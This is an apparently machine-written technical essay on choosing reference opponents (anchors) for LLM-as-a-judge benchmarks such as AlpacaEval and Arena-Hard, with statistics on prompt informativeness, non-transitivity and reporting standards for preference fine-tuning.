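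Since March 2024, AlpacaEval has reported length-controlled win rates by default. It uses a logistic regression, as Stiennon and colleagues did for Reddit summaries, to estimate how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the anchor's. The anchor therefore also sets the length at which models are compared.

This correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. It can change scores a lot. In the May 2024 snapshot, it raised GPT-4's score from 23.6% to 38.1%. Yi-Large Preview led the leaderboard with 57.5% to GPT-4o's 51.3% before the correction, but GPT-4o led with 57.5% to Yi-Large Preview's 51.9% after it.

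Other biases remain. In the same snapshot, Llama-3-8B tuned with SimPO has a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, a far larger commercial model, at 40.5%. The small model probably ranked higher because its training had suited it to this kind of prompt and judge, not because it was generally more capable.

Klu notes that the official AlpacaEval leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024, so it includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026.

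### Arena-Hard's older opponent

The original Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. It compares every model with GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a browsable copy of the results for 72 models. The ten highest-scoring models there have average scores between 67% and 79%, so GPT-4-0314 is no longer a strong opponent for them.

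Arena-Hard's opponent, GPT-4-0314, won only 22.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0 before the length correction, so it is considerably weaker than AlpacaEval's opponent. Yet the small models in the SimPO experiments generally scored lower on Arena-Hard, presumably because its prompts are harder and its judging differs. Adjusting for the opponent alone therefore can't convert a score on one benchmark into a score on the other.

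### The strongest model makes the worst anchor

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of anchor matters. They used 22 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B, and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, which adds creative writing to the earlier version. Each of five open-weight judges compared every pair of models on every prompt and chose one of five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

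Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the pairs gave a reference ranking for each judge. The researchers then pretended that they had only the comparisons with one model, used that model as the anchor and ranked the others again. They did this for all 22 models and measured the agreement between each anchor's ranking and the reference ranking with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

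A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so tau also gives the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order with each anchor. These are six of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. "Human ranking" means the Chatbot Arena ranking.

| Anchor | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Tau with the human ranking |
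|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 10 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 15 | 0.381 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor, and one of the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, was nearly as bad. Plotting tau against the anchor's rank gives an inverted U, with the best anchors in the middle. Organisers often instead choose a very strong model as a gold standard or a very weak one as a minimum.

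All five judges did worst with o3 as the anchor, whether the standard was the all-pairs ranking or the human one. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, o3's tau fell to 0.662. The evidence about weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was near the bottom as an anchor with three judges but better than average with the two GPT-OSS judges. Those two ranked the models differently, so Maverick may not have been weak by their rankings.

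On AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best anchors, with a tau of 0.964. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was the worst, at 0.600. The second worst, at 0.782, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same one that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Tau with the human ranking varied by 0.18 across the five judges when they compared all pairs, and by 0.16 to 0.30 across the 22 anchors, depending on the judge. But the range tends to be wider among 22 candidates than among five, so the standard deviation is a fairer measure. It is about 0.07 for judges and between 0.04 and 0.07 for anchors. The choice of judge may therefore matter slightly more, but researchers usually give it far more thought than the choice of anchor.

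### How an extreme anchor wastes prompts

No model beat o3, the anchor, on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't show which of the models is better. If k of 21 models beat the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs of models. That is none when k is 0 or 21, about 10% when k is 1, and 52% when k is 10 or 11. A middling anchor produces many prompts that separate about half the pairs, while a very strong or weak one produces many that separate none.

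Don-Yehiya and colleagues define an anchor's informativeness as the share of cases, over all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models get different verdicts against it. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, this ranged from 45% for o3 to 61% for o3 Mini, and more informative anchors generally gave better rankings (R² = 0.59). Even with o3 Mini, the two models got the same verdict in 39% of cases, which didn't help to rank them. The figure for o3 would be lower if clear and slight losses counted as the same verdict. The researchers' ranking methods treat them the same, so the final ranking uses even less of the information about the models compared with o3.

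These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose that one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of informative prompts must be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^{2} \approx 617$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a difference. Only some prompts are informative, so the total number of prompts the benchmark needs is 617 divided by the anchor's informativeness.

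| Share of informative prompts the better model wins | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect the differences in the lower two rows but not the one in the first row, even with the best anchor. A test that also uses the size of each win still needs about 930 prompts with an average anchor. If the judge only picked a winner, the 55% row would correspond to a difference of about 4.5 points between the two models' win rates against o3. Many preference fine-tuning papers report leads of about that size.

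The calculation uses the same average informativeness for every pair of models. Two closely matched models probably get the same verdict more often than the average pair does, so telling them apart may take more prompts than the table shows.

In the experiment, the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking improved as the number of prompts grew, and at about 600 prompts it nearly matched that of the all-pairs ranking. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed well below that level even with all 750 prompts. A bad anchor is easy to spot in advance, because ten prompts and at least three models were enough to produce estimates of informativeness that had a correlation of more than 0.86 with the true values.

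### When changing the anchor reverses a ranking

Rankings can also depend on the choice of fixed opponent because the judge is inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts to look for non-transitive preferences, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main judge. It found one cycle in the models' overall results, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

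When one of the three models is the anchor, it gets a win rate of 50%, the model that beats it ranks above it, and the model that loses to it ranks below it.

| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B |

Each model ranks first with one anchor and last with another. With Yi-34B as the anchor, Qwen1.5-72B ranks above Claude 3 Opus, although Claude 3 Opus wins when the judge compares them directly.

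This cycle appeared only when the researchers used one judgment per prompt, with the two responses in random order. It disappeared when they averaged four judgments, two in each order. Judges often favour a response because of its position, and averaging over both orders removes much of that effect. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead of averaging over both, which requires fewer judgments but raises the risk of such cycles.

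Inconsistency on single prompts was also modest with a good judge. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of prompts for three models of similar strength and 4.0% for three clearly different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on more than 20% for both sets of models. These counts treat any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so they include cases where A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. Without this rule, neither judge's rate exceeded 2.9%.

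Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with all 20 anchors, although the researchers had averaged over both orders and found no cycles. This test is strict, because a model fails if it swaps places with a neighbour under just one anchor, and some swaps would happen by chance. But rankings can also change when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose each response has a fixed quality from 0 to 10 and the judge always prefers the higher-quality response. Model A scores 9 on a fifth of the prompts and 3 on the rest, and model B scores 5 on all of them.

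| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A weak anchor that always scores 4 | 20% | 100% |
| A strong anchor that always scores 8 | 20% | 0% |
| Each other | 20% | 80% |

Model A ranks above model B when the fixed opponent is strong, because only A ever gives an outstanding answer, but B ranks higher when the opponent is weak, because it never gives a poor one. The judge is right in both cases, since comparison with a strong opponent measures how often a model gives outstanding answers and comparison with a weak one measures how often it avoids poor ones.

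Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared several rankings of the 20 models with Chatbot Arena's. The table shows how many of the 190 pairs of models each ranking ordered differently from Chatbot Arena, calculated from their Kendall correlations.

| | GPT-4 Turbo as anchor | All pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 35 | 30 |
| Length-controlled preferences | 17 | 13 |

Comparing every model with every other corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18. The table somewhat favours length control, because the Chatbot Arena ranking it uses also adjusts for style. Still, length was the larger problem for GPT-4 Turbo on this set of models, so *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to clean judges' training data, seems to overstate the problem when it says non-transitivity severely undermines judges' reliability.

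Xu, Ruis and colleagues also tested a tournament that repeatedly matches a new model with opponents of similar estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 this way takes about five opponents instead of 20, and the rankings were almost as good as those from comparing every pair of models.

### One benchmark name, several opponents

Researchers who fine-tune small models often find that GPT-4 Turbo is too strong to be a useful opponent. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) puts its AlpacaEval 2.0 results in an appendix because the models' scores were too close together. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all its models had low win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, so it keeps the benchmark but replaces GPT-4 Turbo's responses with those of the SFT model. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for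 Large Language Models* (2024) uses both kinds of opponent and calls both comparisons AlpacaEval 2.0.

The SFT model is a sensible opponent for these experiments because any score below 50% is an immediate sign of a failed run. A score of 12% against GPT-4 Turbo doesn't by itself show whether fine-tuning improved or damaged the model.

In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) used AlpacaEval 2.0's prompts and length control to test a new training method called MMPO. They compared each trained model with its own SFT version and averaged the verdicts of two newer judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so their results are not AlpacaEval scores in the usual sense. The best MMPO model with 135 million parameters won 68.1% of the time, and the best with 8 billion won 63.4%.

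The tiny model's win rate measures only its improvement over its own very weak starting point. Someone who mistook these win rates for leaderboard scores would conclude that it had beaten a model about 60 times its size, and also GPT-4o, which had 57.5% on the official leaderboard in May 2024. Najafi and Fyshe warn readers not to compare win rates across model sizes, but a later paper that copies the number into a table can easily omit the warning.

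*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates against several opponents. It proposes variants of DPO that also learn from how much better the preferred response is, and tests them on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The opening chart averages win rates against the reference policy on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A later chart shows win rates against GPT-4 under the same benchmark names, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. An appendix compares every pair of training methods directly.

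The paper's main method, RDPO, was the best on average against the reference policy. Against GPT-4, it was the best in three of six experiments and second or third in the others. These results agree fairly well, which makes the claim more convincing than either chart would alone. The captions and text identify the opponents, so the only danger is that someone will quote a number with the benchmark's name but not the opponent's.

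### Do these findings apply to variants of one 7B model?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models from different developers, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20. Neither team tested the comparison found in a typical preference fine-tuning paper, which is between five or ten versions of the same small model trained with different losses.

The argument about wasted prompts does apply, probably with more force, because GPT-4 Turbo is much further ahead of a 7B model from 2023 or 2024 than o3 was ahead of the other strong models in the Arena-Hard experiment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of prompts needed to detect a small improvement is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's win rate against the opponent.

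| Win rate against the opponent | Prompts needed, relative to an equal opponent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 5.3 |
| 2% | 12.8 |

Zhong and colleagues' PPO and DPO models won 12.9% and 12.2% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo before the length correction. At win rates this low, a researcher needs more than twice as many prompts as with an equal opponent. An SFT model that loses 70% of comparisons with the trained models would require only 1.2 times as many prompts as an equal opponent.

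A strong anchor may also favour the wrong variants. Against GPT-4 Turbo, as against the strong anchor in the example above, a 7B model wins mainly through occasional outstanding answers. A loss that makes the model more reliable without improving its best answers could make it better for most users but barely change its score.

The exact correlations don't carry over to variants of one model, which are often so similar that random variation would scramble their order even with an ideal anchor. Tau would probably be lower with any anchor. The best anchor would also be a different model. Gemma 3 27B was in the middle of the group in the 2026 experiment, but it would easily beat most 7B models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that a good anchor has to match the models under comparison. Where there is a natural opponent, such as the method that a new one modifies, they recommend using it.

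Direct comparisons between variants also have a weakness. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were least consistent when the models were close in strength, and variants of one model are closer than any three models that Xu, Ruis and colleagues chose for their tests. Averaging over both orders of the responses is therefore especially important, and it only doubles the number of judgments. For six variants and 805 prompts, comparing all 15 pairs in both orders takes 24,150 judgments, compared with 4,830 for one pass against an anchor. At AlpacaEval's advertised price of under $10 for each model's run, all 15 comparisons would cost less than $300.

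## Proposals for standard reference points

Comparing every pair of variants takes little effort, but researchers still have to decide which comparisons matter, who prepares the baseline and what to report alongside the result. Several groups have proposed common rules for these decisions. Each proposal corrects a different fault, so a paper can follow one fully and still have a weak baseline.

### What preference data can establish alone

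Zhang and Ranganath base their argument for win rate on how preference data is produced. A researcher chooses the prompts and the two sources of responses, and a judge picks the better response in each pair. Zhang and Ranganath call an evaluation of a model "grounded" in such data if it meets two conditions.

Preference-consistency requires that when there is only one prompt, one response from the model and one from the opponent, the score is h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response and h is any strictly increasing function. Prevalence-consistency requires scores to average over mixtures. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

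Any model is a mixture of single responses, so the averaging condition reduces every evaluation to an average over comparisons between single responses. Preference-consistency then requires each comparison's score to be h(p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The only grounded evaluation is therefore the average of h(p) over the prompts and both sides' responses, which is the ordinary win rate when h(p) = p.

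The proof is sound, so any objection must be to its conditions, of which averaging is the more debatable. It excludes, for example, the chance that at least one of eight responses beats the opponent's, which may matter to people who can ask a chatbot to try again. Preference data also can't distinguish a slightly worse answer from a dangerous one if the judge always rejects both. Measures of factual accuracy or safety need information from outside the comparisons, and Zhang and Ranganath's result is no reason to leave them out. Win rates alone would not have shown the 21 points of mathematical accuracy that SimPO lost at its highest learning rate.

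The choice of h also matters more than "a form of win rate" suggests, because two grounded evaluations can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while model B has a 99% chance on half the prompts and 15% on the others. Model A has the better ordinary win rate, 60% against 57%. If h converts each probability to log-odds, B is well ahead, with an average of 1.43 against 0.41.

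### What the argument leaves open about the opponent

The user chooses the opponent, and Zhang and Ranganath note that different opponents generally make different models optimal. However, they prove that if each response has a reward and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, one policy has the highest possible win rate against every opponent, because a higher reward makes a response more likely to beat any given alternative.

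This guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies can still depend on the opponent. The uneven and steady models from the leaderboard example show this if their scores are read as Bradley–Terry rewards. A gets 9 on a fifth of the prompts and 3 on the rest, and B always gets 5. Against an opponent with a reward of 4, A wins 41% of the time and B wins 73%. Against an opponent with a reward of 8, A wins 15% and B wins 5%, so the ranking reverses even though the judge follows Bradley–Terry perfectly.

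Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would solve this problem. Under Bradley–Terry, the opponent's strength shifts every model's average by the same amount, so model B leads model A by 0.8 against either opponent. But the judge has to supply accurate probabilities. A response with a 99.99% chance of winning counts twice as much as one with a 99% chance, and a judge that only names a winner gives infinite log-odds.

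Zhang and Ranganath also supply a reference point that researchers can calculate without training anything. Suppose that the SFT model writes both responses in each pair, and that a new model learns perfectly to imitate the preferred ones. Its win rate over the SFT model is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y'}\,P(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y'\mid x)\Big]$$

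With a perfectly consistent judge and no ties, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two thirds, the same as for best-of-2. An inconsistent judge lowers the win rate. A win rate above two thirds against the SFT model must therefore come from more than imitating preferred responses. This limit does not apply to datasets like UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses.

In an experiment on a public set of assistant conversations, imitation came close to its predicted win rate, while RLHF with PPO fell well below its prediction. A gap like this can be a sign of a badly optimised baseline, as can a loss to the SFT model. The size of the KL penalty also made a large difference. On Anthropic's dialogue data, RLHF's win rate over the starting model ranged from 54.6% to 70.5% across four values of the penalty coefficient β.

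### When to use an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues turned their anchor experiments into a rule for choosing opponents:

- If there is a natural baseline, such as the method that a new one modifies, compare each model with that and draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With no natural baseline and up to three models, compare every pair. Three models make three pairs, so this takes no more judgments than an outside anchor would.
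- With four or more models and no need for a complete ranking, run only the comparisons of interest and report those win rates.
- For a complete ranking, pick an anchor from the middle of the group, check its informativeness on a small sample, and publish that figure with the results.

The rule would prevent wasteful comparisons of small models with GPT-4 Turbo, and it takes almost no extra work. In the researchers' tests, the strongest and weakest models always ranked among the three least informative anchors in a trial with only ten prompts.

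The middle of a group of models shifts as better models arrive, so a leaderboard's organisers must either keep an anchor that grows less useful or change it and lose comparability with old scores. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that anchors need continual recalibration.

A more serious problem for preference fine-tuning is that a new method's developers usually train the natural baseline themselves. If they train it badly, the direct comparison will exaggerate their gain. Measuring informativeness won't reveal this, because it shows how well an anchor separates other models, not how well the anchor was trained. The rule therefore works best with a further check that the baseline beats its own SFT model.

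### Shared baselines: AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) released tested implementations of PPO, best-of-n and several other methods so that each research team would not have to build its own PPO. They also released a cheap substitute for human feedback. All the methods started from LLaMA 7B after SFT on 10,000 examples and used 10,000 preference pairs. The researchers then compared every model with text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts. They chose this baseline partly because it was about as good as their own models, which is close to the rule that Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed three years later.

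The simulated judge is a pool of 13 differently prompted language models. For training data, the researchers also flipped a quarter of its verdicts at random, because real annotators are inconsistent. When they used a single consistent GPT-4 prompt instead, over-optimisation disappeared and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human feedback.

| Method | Win rate, simulated feedback and judges | Win rate, human feedback and judges |
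|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Best-of-n (n = 1,024 in simulation) | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, told to be brief | 61.4% | 52.9% |

Putting all these methods in one table shows more about the source of the gain than comparing PPO with SFT alone. Imitating the preferred responses did not help, so the gain came from using the comparisons between responses. Adding 42,000 demonstrations also did not help much, though better demonstrations might have helped more. The InstructGPT experiments did not include a comparison with additional demonstrations.

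The last row shows how commercial baselines can mislead. Human judges ranked a 7-billion-parameter PPO model above ChatGPT, but Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for responses under 1,000 characters, and the judges preferred longer responses. On AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different judge, ChatGPT without that instruction won 89% of the time and the PPO model won 44%.

Simulated judgments for evaluation cost about $12 per 1,000, compared with $300 for human ones. Most methods trained in under two hours on one eight-GPU machine. The rankings from the simulated and human versions correlated at 0.98, or 0.94 when models trained outside the project were excluded.

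A simulator that ranks methods correctly doesn't necessarily produce good models. Human judges gave AlpacaFarm's PPO model trained on simulated feedback a win rate of only 43%, no better than the SFT model it started from. Someone who downloaded it as a baseline for a human evaluation would be using a failed run. Reusing the published settings doesn't solve this either, since Dubois and colleagues found that simulated and human feedback need different KL penalties. Mahadik and colleagues later found that DPO settings transfer poorly between datasets and model sizes. Shared code can prevent bugs in a baseline, but each team still has to tune the baseline itself. AlpacaFarm also validated its methods on only one base model and on fairly simple, single-turn requests.

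### Shared code and statistical tests: OXRL

Li proposes OXRL as a common benchmark for training methods. It implements 51 of them, and a researcher can add another by writing one loss function. The released package includes the settings for every experiment, the raw outputs and the statistical protocol, which requires five runs per variant and a Bonferroni-corrected test against DPO. Comparing methods this way would remove differences between codebases and make it harder to present a lucky run as an improvement. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705.

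The main objection is that shared settings do not suit every method equally well, as SimPO's unusually low β showed. Another is that a bug in shared code affects everyone who uses it. The bug that made OXRL ignore the random seed did not obviously favour any method, but it invalidated the statistics by hiding the variation between seeds. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, which looked like perfect reliability, but averaged 49.08% after the fix. Li sensibly advises researchers to check that changing the seed affects the results, and identical scores are an easy warning sign to spot.

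Li also varied the evaluation prompt by model size. The 0.5B models got no worked examples and the 1.5B and 7B models got eight, which complicates comparisons across sizes.

Extra DPO runs could also help the protocol detect smaller differences in all 19 comparisons, since each one includes DPO. If all methods vary equally between runs, using 22 DPO runs instead of five would cut the standard error of each difference by about 22%. The 17 additional runs would cost only about $50, at the study's average of about one GPU-hour per run.

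Li's advice to test methods at the model size one intends to deploy is sound, and Mahadik and colleagues' DPO tuning results support it. The advice to prefer SimPO at 7B and above is much weaker, because SimPO's lead at that size came from one effective run and disappeared under a more lenient grading rule.

### A curve instead of one checkpoint

Comparing methods at a single checkpoint confuses how efficiently each method earns reward with how far the researchers let the model drift from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this in their film-review experiment by plotting reward against KL divergence from that policy.

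A simple model shows how misleading one checkpoint can be. If the reference policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the optimal policy for a given β gains s²/β in average reward and has a KL divergence of s²/2β². Eliminating β gives the largest possible gain at a KL divergence of K:

$$\Delta R_{\max} = s\sqrt{2K}$$

Quadrupling the KL should therefore double the achievable reward gain. Suppose one method gains 1.5s at 2 nats and another gains 2.4s at 8 nats. Comparing the gains at these checkpoints favours the second method, but it achieved only 60% of the gain possible at its KL, while the first achieved 75%.

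Outside such controlled experiments, nobody knows the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates on summaries and dialogue. The training reward model's score would be a poor substitute on the vertical axis, because it keeps rising during over-optimisation.

A better option is to plot each checkpoint's win rate over the SFT model, as decided by a separate judge. At AlpacaFarm's prices, judging 20 checkpoints on 805 prompts each would cost less than $200, and the KL can be estimated without a judge. Training would cost more, since the film-review curves took 22 runs.

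KL divergence also depends on response length. Rafailov and colleagues add up the divergence over all the tokens in a response, so a model that drifts by 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 5 nats on 100-token responses and 10 nats on 200-token ones. A method that produces longer answers will appear to have drifted further even if the drift per token is no greater. Researchers should report average response length beside the curve.

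### A minimum standard for reporting

Tu and colleagues wrote their minimum standard for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but they suggest that researchers can reuse it for SFT and RLHF. It has three parts:

1. Give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. Plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and report the average and spread over at least three seeds.
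2. Alongside accuracy, report how often each model declined to answer, how accurate the models were on questions that both attempted, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. If a language model acts as judge, score the same outputs under several judging prompts and report the spread.
3. Check each test set for contamination, and include at least one set that shows no sign of it.

For the match between confidence and accuracy, they suggest expected calibration error. It groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

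$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_g-\mathrm{confidence}_g\big|$$

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3.

These measures can support a claimed gain as well as undermine it. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, left 81 factual questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted also rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, and calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.32, which suggests that R1 wasn't answering more questions merely out of overconfidence. For the 14B Qwen models, by contrast, accuracy on shared questions fell after reinforcement learning, and calibration error was higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the ordinary chat version.

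The first part of the standard suits preference fine-tuning well. A researcher can apply best-of-n to both the SFT model and the trained model, then plot their win rates as n grows. In the WebGPT experiment, such a plot would have shown a benefit from PPO with one answer per question and almost none with 64. Testing several judging prompts is equally useful, since a change of wording reversed GPT-4's ranking of DPO and PPO in the 2023 summary comparison. Calibration is harder to apply because most open-ended requests have no single right answer.

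A more important gap is that "matched budgets" here covers only sampling, so researchers could meet every requirement after trying 48 settings for their own method and one for the baseline. They would also need to publish the search range and number of trials for each method.

The seed requirement is also ambiguous. Tu and colleagues don't specify that the seeds must be training seeds, and three sets of samples from one trained model can't show whether another training run would have failed. Three is also very few. If scores are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, about twice as far as with five runs.

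Tu and colleagues acknowledge that all this makes evaluation more expensive. For a chat benchmark with 805 prompts, using three seeds and three judging prompts would raise the cost from about $10 to $87 at AlpacaFarm's prices. Training every model three times would usually cost far more.

### What researchers have taken up

AlpacaFarm's evaluation has had the most visible influence. AlpacaEval draws on the same five collections of prompts and at first used the same opponent. AlpacaFarm's shared baselines had less influence on the SimPO paper, which used AlpacaEval 2 but trained its own baselines. Length matching has spread through AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates.

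Researchers also share a lot of software. Li ran his fixed tests with the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a public library, as did Mahadik and colleagues. Mahadik and colleagues trained with TRL, which Zhang and Ranganath also used for PPO. Using the same library doesn't guarantee the same protocol, since users still choose the prompt, the number of examples and the grading rule.

The rules on seeds, search budgets and anchors are recommendations in papers, and authors are free to ignore them. The October 2026 study by Mahadik and colleagues follows them only in part. It specifies the search grid, reports the training cost, compares DPO with its SFT starting point and uses two judges, but it has only one training seed per setting.

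### The DPO and SimPO papers against the proposals

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite the 2023 DPO paper and the 2024 SimPO paper as examples of anchor-based evaluation. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against a wider range of alternatives, including two prompted base models, while the SimPO paper describes its tuning much more fully. A dash in the table means that the paper's main comparisons include no such result.

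| Item | DPO paper (2023) | SimPO paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT opponent | Scored against the same references as DPO; also compared directly with PPO | Scored against the same anchors as SimPO |
| Prompted opponent | GPT-J with no examples; Pythia-2.8B with two | — |
| Best-of-n | Yes, up to 128 samples on dialogue | — |
| Head-to-head result | DPO against PPO on summaries | — |
| Stated search budget | 22 runs on film reviews only | Search ranges for every method in the original comparison |
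| Several seeds | Only for imitation of preferred responses, on film reviews | — |
| Matched KL or length | Reward–KL curve on film reviews | Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 |
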